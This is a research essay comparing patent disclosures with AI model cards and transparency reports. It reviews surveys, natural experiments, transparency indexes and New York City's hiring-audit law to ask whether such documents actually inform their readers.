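Research managers may not know what their staff read. For *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor with a doctorate in physics, surveyed 211 researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. She chose the field partly because she had worked in it and partly because it was a hard test. Nanotechnologists had an active scientific literature to read instead, so patents might have been even less useful to them than to engineers in more applied fields.

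In an article for IPWatchdog, a patent news site, she reported that 64 percent of them, or about 135 people, had read patents. Of those looking for scientific rather than legal information, 60 percent had found something technically useful. Some had found sample-preparation recipes that no journal had published. One said that patents had suggested plausible explanations for the team's experimental results, and another used them to avoid repeating work that had already failed. One respondent trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps" from what they publish.

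But only about 51 of the patent readers (38 percent) thought the patents they had read were reproducible. In effect, most doubted that those patents met the legal test of enablement.

One commenter on the article objected that a reader from the wrong specialism might well find a patent impossible to follow. A later survey, Ouellette's *Who reads patents?* (2017), extended the work to other fields and addressed this objection by asking researchers whether they could recreate the invention in the last patent they had read in their own field. In every field, fewer than 45 percent said yes, according to Freilich's *Irreplicable Patents*.

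### Chemists and software engineers

The 2017 survey also found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turn to patents for technical information more than researchers in other fields do. The economists Alfonso Gambardella, Dietmar Harhoff and Sadao Nagaoka found a similar difference between fields when they asked inventors in the United States, Europe and Asia how much time patent documents had saved them in making their inventions. The median was 5.9 hours and the mean 12.2, which indicates that a minority saved a great deal of time. The average was 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communication.

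Chemists have several advantages when reading patents. Their databases include the contents of patents, so a search for a compound will find it wherever the inventor described it. Drug companies usually patent a compound years before regulators let them sell it, so rivals can read about it long before they can buy and analyse it. Patents can also contain more than papers do. A chemist commenting on Ouellette's article said that a drug's first patent application may describe hundreds of related compounds, while the papers that follow typically cover fewer than twenty.

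The law contributes to the difference. Chien explains that courts demand more detail in unpredictable fields such as chemistry than in computing, where they accept a high-level description because a competent programmer can supply the rest. Programmers may therefore learn little from patents written this way.

There is little survey evidence on software engineers. Ouellette expected their answers to differ greatly from those of pharmaceutical researchers, but the closest measurement is the one hour saved in digital communication. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. End Software Patents, which campaigns against such patents, quotes an engineer who could not recognise his own inventions in "patentese" and a programmer who called the patents on his own work "mungo mumbo jumbo". The group had reason to pick the angriest quotations, but they are consistent with the survey figure.

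AI models share features with both sides of this divide. They are software, and new versions come out so quickly that a two-year-old document would usually describe a product nobody uses. But their behaviour is unpredictable in the way that chemistry is, and what chemists get from patents is largely experimental results. The test results in a system card are the same kind of information, and they are probably the part that an expert reader would find hardest to work out by reasoning alone.

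### Testing the sceptics against the numbers

Fear of liability has the least support as a reason researchers avoid patents. Only 3 of the 211 nanotechnologists seemed to be avoiding patents because of it, and in 2017 Ouellette again found that few researchers were. A commenter on IPWatchdog doubted this, arguing that anyone who knows enough law to avoid patents also knows not to admit it. But knowing about a patent exposes a company to higher damages, so a legally cautious respondent would have had more reason to hide reading patents than avoiding them, and 64 percent admitted to reading them.

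The better reply is that Ouellette's survey reached the wrong people, because basic researchers were still doing most of the work in nanotechnology, and patent owners seldom sue them. In a late 2004 survey described in The Scientist, the sociologist John Walsh and colleagues found that only 5 percent of academic laboratory scientists regularly checked for patents on work related to their research. These scientists were not afraid of patents, and many were ignoring the legal risk. Engineers whose company lawyers forbid them to read patents are in a different position, and neither of Ouellette's findings rules out that such bans work.

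Ouellette's first survey partly supports the complaint about patent language. Respondents objected to obscure writing, repetition and inventors who seemed to be hiding things, but most of those looking for scientific information found some. Surveys can hardly test Machlup's argument, because a reader who learned something from a patent cannot say whether she would have learned it elsewhere a year later.

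Rantanen defends the patent system in *Peripheral Disclosure* by arguing that inventors who have a patent can safely discuss elsewhere what they would otherwise have kept quiet. This concedes much of the sceptics' case, because he does not try to show that the patent document itself informs anyone. If he is right, some of the credit that managers gave to publications and informal exchanges might belong to the patent system, but not to the patent specification, which is the part that resembles a system card.

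### What a reader's own report can show

All of these surveys measure what people believe about their reading, so they can understate or overstate how much people learn from patents. They may understate it because of what the legal scholar Robert Merges calls "inadvertent plagiarism", in which an engineer absorbs an idea from a patent and forgets where it came from. They may overstate it because people who enjoy reading patents may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about them. Most of the company surveys also date from the 1980s and 1990s, before people could search patents or competing sources of information from their desks.

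A more basic problem is that a patent can be useful without being reproducible. A reader can benefit from a single paragraph that contains a good idea or warns of a dead end, but to rebuild the invention she needs every step, and one missing temperature may prevent her from doing it. So 60 percent of one group could find patents useful even though only 38 percent of readers thought them reproducible.

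The 38 percent figure also reflects opinion, since the survey did not require respondents to test the patents in a laboratory. Some may have called a patent irreproducible because following it would take months of routine work, although the law permits patents to require such work. Others may have been too confident. Papers may not be much more reproducible. Freilich cites an attempt to repeat preclinical experiments (laboratory and animal studies that precede trials in people) from respected journals, in which about 90 percent failed.

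Ouellette has proposed a more direct test of what readers can do with a patent. Researchers would write fictitious software patents with different amounts of detail, give them to programmers, and compare how long each programmer took to produce a working program and how well it ran. A survey of system-card readers would have the same weakness as the patent surveys, because readers who called the cards useful might still be no better at predicting what the model will do than people who hadn't read them.

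### Experts who read the patents themselves

In addition to using the questionnaire, Ouellette and some former colleagues from nanotechnology chose individual patents and read them as specialists. They found technical information that was not in the scientific literature, which counts against the claim that patents merely repeat what is already public. They also found that many of the patents left out details they would have needed to reproduce the invention. The survey's respondents had reached the same two conclusions. There were few readers, and like the survey's respondents, they judged the instructions without following them, but they were close to the hypothetical skilled person used as a standard in patent law.

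Freilich used a larger sample and a more mechanical method. She randomly selected 500 preclinical experiments from life-science patents and patent applications, scored each against a checklist that the journal *Nature* had developed for its authors, and compared the results with published scores for scientific papers.

| What the experiment's description included | Patents | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
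| Sample size | 62% | More than 70% |
| Random assignment | 12% | About 15% |
| Blinding (hiding from the experimenters which subjects got the treatment) | 4% | About 20% |
| Any statistical analysis | 63% | More than 90% |

Freilich concludes that most patented inventions in the life sciences probably do not work and that others could not replicate them. A poor score alone does not show that an invention failed, because a lawyer may have left out the details of a sound experiment. Freilich checked for this and found that scores varied with the institution that had done the research but not with the law firm that had drafted the patent. When the same people had written both a patent and a paper, the two scored about the same. Patents on drugs that regulators later approved scored better than the rest. These results are good evidence that the weakness often lies in the experiment, but they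 are only indirect evidence of failure, since nobody repeated the 500 experiments.

If she is right about the cause, better writing would not help much. Inventors file early, often based on preliminary work, so a patent can be uninformative because its author did not yet have the information readers want.

### Experiments that nobody carried out

Some experiments described in patents never took place. An American patent can include "prophetic examples", which describe a procedure the inventor has not tried and the result the inventor expects. The patent office formally recognised the practice in 1981. Its main condition is that the drafter must not describe a predicted experiment in the past tense.

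One recent patent describes a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. The patient did not exist, and real experiments had found the substance to be extremely toxic.

In *Prophetic Patents*, Freilich (2019) used verb tense to identify prophetic examples among 12.3 million examples from 2.2 million American patents and applications in chemistry and biology, published between 1976 and 2017. At least 17 percent of the examples were prophetic, and about a quarter of the patents that had examples contained at least one prophetic example. Researchers say that patents help them most in these same fields.

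Patent lawyers know the tense rule, but scientists generally do not. *Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) describes a check of 100 randomly chosen patents that contained only prophetic examples and that a scientific article or book had cited for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citing work did not make clear that the point was a prediction. One of these works stated that a chemical reaction "has been carried out", but the patent it cited reported no real data.

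The sample consists of the patents most likely to mislead, so the finding does not mean that scientists misread 99 percent of what they take from patents. Authors also sometimes cite documents they have barely read. Even so, the finding shows that the surveys can miss misreadings, because a chemist who believed a made-up result would sincerely report that she had found useful technical information.

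Freilich and Ouellette also interviewed 26 professionals who draft patents in these fields. The drafters said that prophetic examples extend a patent to variations the inventor has not had the time or money to test. They agreed that a patent would be just as strong if it labelled its predictions as predictions. Several mentioned, as an advantage of omitting the label, that investors might mistake the examples for real experiments. Freilich and Ouellette want the patent office to require a plain heading such as "hypothetical experiment". Readers of a system card likewise need to know what testers observed and what the company only expects to happen in conditions it has not tested.

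### Specifications written by AI

A patent may look convincing to a patent examiner too. For *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025) had AI tools write patent specifications and then judged the results. Victoria Fang had been a patent examiner, and Nicholas Ouellette is an engineering professor at Stanford, where Lisa Ouellette also works. According to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they tested two patent-drafting products, Edge and Vaero, and the general chatbot ChatGPT-4o on four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two of the technologies existed and were well documented, while the other two were hypothetical and nobody knew how to build them.

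For the existing technologies, the tools generally gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, but they included some false or misleading statements. For the hypothetical ones, no tool produced a workable solution. Each generated a credible-looking specification that was wrong or speculative, with no warning that the solution wouldn't work. The authors thought the specifications for both kinds of technology would often have satisfied examiners at their current level of scrutiny.

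The test was small, and the tools date from 2024. Newer models are much more capable and might solve some problems that these tools could not. But the finding about examiners does not depend on how good the tools are, because a human drafter could also write fluently about a machine that does not work, although AI makes it easy to do so in bulk.

*Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) draws on interviews, public records and decisions to explain why examiners approve patents with poor disclosures. It found that examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new. When they do object to a disclosure, it is usually because part of what the owner claims has no support at all. Amgen's claim to a vast class of antibodies was rejected on similar grounds. Examiners and courts rarely ask whether the support provided is sound. Journal peer reviewers ask this routinely,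 and often find faulty methods or analysis, but patent examiners have little time, limited training and weak incentives to do the same.

An official who checks an AI company's transparency report against the list in SB 53 could make the same mistake, unless they also have the time and technical knowledge to review the company's tests as a scientist would.

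## What natural experiments and field trials show about publishing disclosures

The surveys recorded what readers thought they learned from patents, but economists have also studied what inventors did when patents became easier to access, came out sooner or explained more. Most of this work relies on natural experiments, which use a change in law or circumstance to compare similar cases that it did and did not affect. For model cards, researchers have run a small field trial, in which they made the change themselves.

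### Separating disclosure from exclusion

A patent discloses an invention but also stops others from using it. If few people build on a patented invention, others may have learned nothing from the specification, or they may have learned a great deal but had no right to use it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones.

Inventors also choose what to patent. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patented human genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. To account for this, they used both successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and concluded that gene patents had on average made no important difference to later research and products. This result estimates the effect of exclusive rights. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers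 instead need cases where access to the patent text changes but the exclusive rights stay the same.

### Patent libraries

Before the internet, an American who wanted to search and read full patents had to go to the patent office's headquarters or to a designated library. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the eastern seaboard. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. Because patent rights were national, the opening of a patent library in Seattle made it much easier for inventors there to read about patented inventions without changing their freedom to use them.

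Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 other libraries, generally in the same states. The comparison libraries already held government documents, so they were the kind of library that could have joined the programme. For the five years before and after each opening, they counted successful patent applications per 100,000 residents. They subtracted the change around the comparison libraries from the change around the patent libraries, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national boom. The method requires the two groups to be on the same trend, though they can start at different levels. Their trends were the same in the five years before the openings.

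In the preferred estimate, a new patent library raised local patenting by 18 percent, or 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 residents. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The effect faded with distance, and there was none between 50 and 100 miles away. The extra patents do not seem to have been trivial, since later inventors cited them about as often as other patents.

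Libraries had to apply to join, so librarians may have applied where invention was about to rise sharply anyway. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out completely, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Librarians would have had to foresee the right year, and the order of the openings looks haphazard. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did. Some librarians also told the researchers that they were drawn partly by the programme's annual training in Washington.

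Patenting might have increased because visitors to the collections learned how the patent system works or met future collaborators there, rather than because they learned about technology. The economists tested these explanations using the wording of the new patents, reasoning that an inventor who learns from distant patents will probably borrow some of their vocabulary. Patents containing words that were new to the region, but not to American patents, made up 56 percent of the increase. Including later local patents that reused those words raised the share to almost 80 percent. Patents with only locally familiar words did not increase significantly, although they should have if the libraries had mainly taught people how to get a patent. Established inventors and teams increased their patenting about as much as new teams did, which is evidence against the explanation that people met collaborators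 at the libraries.

The increase was largest in chemistry, where inventors report saving the most time by reading patents. In the 2018 version of the study, Furman and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared after the internet arrived, as one would expect if access to the text caused it.

Another company's patent led Pfizer to the antibiotic Zithromax. By 1980 Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of an improved relative of erythromycin and was close to giving up. Then its chemists, looking through documents at the patent office, came across a patent from the Yugoslav company Pliva on a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule slightly and applied for their own patent within six months of the publication of Pliva's. Annual sales of Zithromax peaked at $2 billion.

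Some of the information people found in the libraries was commercial. *Access to Patent Information* (2022) reports that acquisitions involving innovative listed companies rose by about 6.4 percent after a patent library opened in their county. A buyer can benefit from knowing what another company has invented without being able to make the inventions itself.

### Publication at 18 months

Until late 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, unless the inventor gave up foreign protection. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

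*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) estimates that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. To measure the law's effects, the paper compares US and European patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the law changed only the American date. The 2022 working-paper version matches 316,563 US patents, filed between 1998 and 2003, with their European "twins". Differences in the quality of inventions cancel out because both twins describe the same one.

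After the law took effect, US patents received 14.7 percent more citations from later patents over ten years than expected from their twins. The gain was only 5.7 percent over five years, and over three years the US patents received fewer citations than expected. The time before a patent received its first few citations fell by 25 to 29 percent. Part of that fall comes from how the economists measured the time, because they started from the filing date and nobody could cite an application while it was secret. They counted the ten-year citations from the date of disclosure, so that figure does not have this problem.

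The law affected these inventions even though anyone could already read their European twins. Hegde and colleagues think this is because inventors search their own country's patents much more thoroughly than foreign ones. The evidence supports them, since the time to the first citation fell by 37 percent in the comparison with Japanese twins, which few Americans could read, and by 20 percent in the equivalent European comparison. The law made little difference for inventions filed through an international system that already sent them to both offices. Publishing a document somewhere is evidently not enough to bring it to the attention of the people who could use it.

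Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, because patent examiners also add them when they search for earlier work, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that theirs cites. Hegde and colleagues checked whether companies had simply begun citing everything more, and found no consistent rise in companies' citations of their own patents.

The law also seems to have reduced duplication. Patents on very similar subjects became slightly less alike, while more distant ones became more similar. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, perhaps because they could see sooner that a rival had invented the same thing first. An inventor can avoid duplicating a rival's work just by learning that the rival is doing it.

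Research spending also did not fall, although the Nobel laureates' warning might suggest it would. The law changed the most for companies in slow fields, so the economists worked out how long patents had typically taken in each company's fields before the law. Listed companies whose delays were one standard deviation longer increased their research spending by 4 percent after the law. This comparison is weaker than the one with twins, because companies in slow and fast fields differ in other ways and the dot-com crash came at about the same time as the law. But the companies' spending had followed similar trends beforehand.

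### Lenient examiners

The libraries and the 1999 law changed where and when people could read patents, but did not directly change how well inventors explained their inventions. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) studied the quality of disclosures more directly, by comparing patent examiners. Some examiners enforce the disclosure rules much less strictly than others, and it is plausibly luck which one an applicant gets. Patents from lenient examiners contained significantly poorer disclosures, and significantly less innovation followed from them.

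This result suggests that pressing applicants for a better explanation matters. But an examiner who is lenient about disclosure may also allow broader claims, and rivals might then stay away because of those claims rather than the poor explanation.

If the result holds, the quality of a disclosure matters as well as its existence, and a strict reviewer with the power to reject a disclosure can improve it. But under California's SB 53, developers don't need anyone's approval to publish a transparency report.

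### Earlier licences and wartime secrecy

The 1999 law also affected the trade in inventions. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical licensing deals happened about ten months sooner once the law was in force. Many came shortly after the 18-month publication date, before the patent office had granted the patent. The paper attributes this to a central, standardised and credible record, which makes it easier for buyers and sellers to find and assess each other. Faster deals are a benefit, but a buyer who has found an inventor can ask for the technical details in private, so the speed of deals is weak evidence of how much the published text explained.

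In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) examined the reverse case, in which a government prevented disclosure. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 applications on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. It cancelled most of the outstanding orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy could have lasted about five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945.

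Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was concentrated in citations from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on work for a time, but not permanently. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

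Gross acknowledges, however, that secrecy orders did much more than prevent publication. They also held up the patent and kept the owner from discussing the invention freely or, in many cases, selling it. The study shows that suppressing all information about an invention slows other people's work, but not how much of that slowdown a published specification alone would have prevented.

### A trial with 42 model cards

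*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of AI documents, run in November 2022, alongside an analysis of some 32,000 existing model cards on Hugging Face. The researchers picked 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled 92 similar models and left their documentation unchanged. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added.

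They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and the results differed. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. The first batch was also not too noisy to show an effect as large as the second batch's 29 percent, since its confidence interval for the models with new cards ends at 5.9 percent. With so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could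 have produced much of the difference.

The paper interprets the trial as evidence of a moderate increase in downloads and calls for larger randomised studies. On a more cautious reading, the trial leaves open whether the cards had any effect. It also covered short cards for models from 2021 and 2022 that anyone could download, whereas Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 describes a model available only through the company's own services or its partners'.

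### Why the surveys look more pessimistic

The effects in the patent studies are small enough to resolve much of their apparent conflict with the scholars who say that engineers learn almost nothing from patents. The average area that gained a patent library had about 725,000 residents, so an extra 3.2 patents per 100,000 comes to roughly 23 a year. A few dozen attentive readers could account for that even if every other engineer in the area never opened a patent, and a survey of the area's engineers would then correctly find that most of them learned nothing from patents.

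The benefits are also uneven. Pfizer's chemists needed only one good patent, and finding it would have justified reading hundreds of useless ones. Surveys about a typical patent, or the last one someone read, tend to miss rare finds like this. The two kinds of evidence are consistent on the differences between fields. Furman and colleagues themselves say that the weaker results outside chemistry give "qualified support" to the critics.

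People can also benefit from patents they have never read. An engineer whose employer forbids reading patents may hear about an invention from a colleague, a supplier or a company that has licensed it.

Evidence from three different changes, in access, timing and the strictness of examiners, makes it hard to maintain Roin's claim that patent disclosures play an insignificant role in spreading research. These studies do not weaken the more modest complaint that most specifications teach most engineers little.

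### What the outcomes measure

The economists inferred learning from what people did after a disclosure, without testing whether readers understood it. Each of their measures could improve for reasons other than learning.

| Outcome | What it records | How it could improve without better understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Patents near a library | Local inventors produced more that was new | An inventor can take an idea from a patent and find out by experiment how it behaves |
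| Citations | A later patent named an earlier one | An examiner may have added the citation, or the inventor may have misread the older patent |
| Research spending | Companies saw more reason to invest | A company can respond to news of a rival's project without knowing how the rival's technology works |
| Earlier licences | A buyer and a seller found each other sooner | The seller can explain the invention privately |
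| Model downloads | Somebody fetched the model | A longer card can make a model look better maintained |

For instance, an inventor who cited a patent after mistaking a prophetic example for a real experiment would add as much to the citation count as one who understood the patent.

Of the three levels of understanding, patent outcomes come closest to measuring rebuilding, because follow-on inventors usually have to make something related to the original. They are much weaker evidence about predicting. Pfizer's chemists learned from Pliva's patent which molecule to start from, and they could make a variant within months. A count of patents would have recorded a success at that point, but Pfizer still had to find out how its version would behave in patients, and American regulators did not approve the drug until 1991.

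For AI models, some of these measures could even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model card clearly explained that the model often follows instructions hidden in emails. The hospital manager might read it, correctly predict trouble with her inbox and choose a different model. The card would have helped her understand the model, but it would have counted as a failure in a trial like the one on Hugging Face.

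## What AI developers' documents contain, and whether mandates changed them

Downloads are a poor measure of how well a model card informs its readers, so most researchers have examined the documents themselves. They list what a developer ought to disclose, then check which items it has disclosed. These content audits show how much developers publish and, where a law has changed, can help show whether the change led them to publish more.

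### A hundred questions for each company

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have audited large AI companies for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), one of the original indicators was whether the developer discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of a satisfactory answer.

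*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition of the index. Thirty-four of its indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. The others cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and what happens after release, such as how people use it. The researchers ask each company to report on its own practices, score the report and discuss the result with the company. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of the 13, including Anthropic, did not supply a report, so the researchers compiled one for each from public information.

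The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
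| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |

Both the index and the set of companies it covered changed between the two editions, so the fall doesn't by itself show a sharp turn towards secrecy. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators for 2025 and made several of the old ones harder to satisfy, so that companies would earn points only for useful information. All four newcomers scored below the average, and several companies from 2024 were no longer in the index. The nine companies with scores in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 6 points rather than 17.

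Even so, seven of those nine scored lower, and large gains at IBM and Writer partly offset the decline among the rest. Meta lost about half its points and Mistral more than two-thirds. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025.

The best evidence that companies became more secretive is that they stopped publishing facts they used to publish. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used to train its model. In 2025 it disclosed neither for its newer model, which a change in the scoring cannot explain.

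### Companies that disclosed because someone was counting

The index has also changed what companies publish. For the first edition, the researchers searched for information that was already public. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and every company they had scored before disclosed something new. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several disclosed for the first time how much computation went into their main models. At AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted for roughly half of each company's points.

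A university team with no legal powers got companies to disclose facts they had previously kept private, but companies can stop answering whenever they like. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 percent of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. This is an argument for a mandate, since a law can at least penalize companies that stop.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that effort matters. Some of the six companies that left the reports to the researchers would probably have earned more points by taking part, so their low scores partly reflect how much they cared about the index.

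Customers may influence disclosure more than researchers or regulators do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. On the indicators about data, computing and other inputs, business-focused companies earned around five times as many points on average as the rest. A bank buying a model can ask where the training data came from and choose another supplier if it dislikes the answer, but an individual chatbot user has no such leverage.

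There is also weak evidence that regulation helps. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that had not. But companies chose whether to sign, and the more open ones may have been more willing to. Most of the difference also came from indicators covering what happens after a model's release, such as rules for users, which reveal little about how the model works.

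### What the companies left out

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, which an engineer would need to rebuild it.

Test results are more useful for predicting how a model will behave, and companies disclosed more about them. Most described a wide range of tests of their models' abilities and risks. But they often gave too little detail about their methods for others to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine the model before release.

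No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on a test's questions may answer them from memory, so a reader who doesn't know the overlap can't tell how well the model would do on new questions. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of medical questions correctly. If none of them were in its training data, a reader can expect it to do about as well on new questions of the same kind. If half of them were, and it had memorised those answers, it got only 80 percent of the unfamiliar questions right.

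Better reporting rules could fix some of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Readers could then judge whether a test was well designed, which they can't do from a score alone. The proposal includes a three-page template, so filling it in should not be a serious obstacle. However, the standard began with only one kind of risk, and it does not cover the hospital manager's worry about hidden instructions in emails.

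In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), auditors scored 12 of the companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The low scores mean that many of the frameworks omit or barely specify things that an experienced safety engineer would look for. Such scores are not surprising, because aviation had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have had a few years.

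### Model cards on Hugging Face

The large companies release only a small fraction of the world's models. Most of the others are on Hugging Face, where Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards in the same study as the field trial. In 2022, fewer than half of the models there had a card, and developers who had written one seldom filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact.

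Four years later, more models have cards. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected data on all the public repositories they could reach and found a card for 66 percent of about 3 million models. But they checked only that the file existed, so the figure includes cards that are nearly empty.

Other audits they summarise found that the documents still lack detail. Of the cards for 11,682 popular datasets, 3.47 percent described where the data came from and 6.81 percent had a section on bias and limitations. In 100 audited model cards, developers usually gave technical details but mostly left out safety information and anything that would help a reader interpret the model's behaviour.

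Averages like these can make the situation look worse than it is for a typical user. In an earlier audit of dataset cards, 86 percent of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9 percent of those that nobody had downloaded. People mostly use the better-documented datasets, and it does not matter much if an abandoned student project has no card.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also looked for signs that the EU's AI Act had changed what developers write. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that neglect their documentation duties. The researchers searched more than 4 million cards, along with discussions and records of changes, for mentions of the Act. After they removed irrelevant matches, such as texts in a language whose code is "aia", just over 1,500 records remained. Fewer than one card in 2,000 would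 have mentioned the Act even if all of those records had been cards.

In the cards that did mention the Act, developers mainly stated who was responsible for compliance, often passing it to whoever used the model. They rarely explained how they had complied. Some stated that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose, which may well have been correct.

This does not show that the Act has had no effect. A developer can improve a card without mentioning the law that prompted it, and many developers on Hugging Face are exempt from most of the duties because they release their models openly. The researchers also collected the cards less than two months after the fines became possible. But the study is evidence against the idea that ordinary developers are busy rewriting their cards to comply with the Act.

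### What a content score cannot show

A content audit checks whether a developer has disclosed something, but usually not whether the disclosure is true. If a company reports that its model resisted 98 percent of attacks, an auditor can mark the result as disclosed without attacking the model. The auditor would generally need access to the model or the test records to check the figure, and would need expertise to judge whether the attacks tested the model well. Freilich's checklist for patented experiments had a similar limit, since it could show that a description was incomplete but not that the experiment had failed.

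The score also doesn't measure whether an item is useful to a particular reader. One system card might list the developer's data sources, energy use, wages and usage policies, and state that the developer tested the model for prompt injection. Another might omit nearly all of this but report how often hidden instructions in emails took over the model, broken down by the type of instruction and the number of attempts. An auditor counting items would prefer the first card, but the hospital manager would learn much more from the second.

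Auditors who use different lists can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov et al., 2025) gave 45 percent of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and put xAI among the best companies at around 80 percent. The Stanford team, which scored an older version of xAI's model, put xAI joint last in the same month. Anthropic's score of 46 was less than half of IBM's, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" because it publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave and the standing instructions it gives them. These documents are probably more helpful for predicting a model's answers than figures on the company's electricity use, but they reveal less about how to build the model.

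The audits are still useful. Outsiders cannot learn from facts that nobody has published, so a very low score is good evidence that they lack information, though a high score is much weaker evidence that they understand the model.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Most of the documents in these audits were voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is an early example of compulsory disclosure. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

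*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might therefore be breaking the law, might have decided that a human makes the real decision, or might not use such a tool at all. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem the researchers named "null compliance".

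The reports that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. In American employment law, a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Most hiring tools may pass this test, but an employer with a worrying result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, so the published audits are not a random sample.

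City enforcement missed many possible violations. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a New York State Comptroller's audit published in December 2025. Both reviews used the same rules, so the difference came from how carefully the reviewers checked.

### Health software and training data

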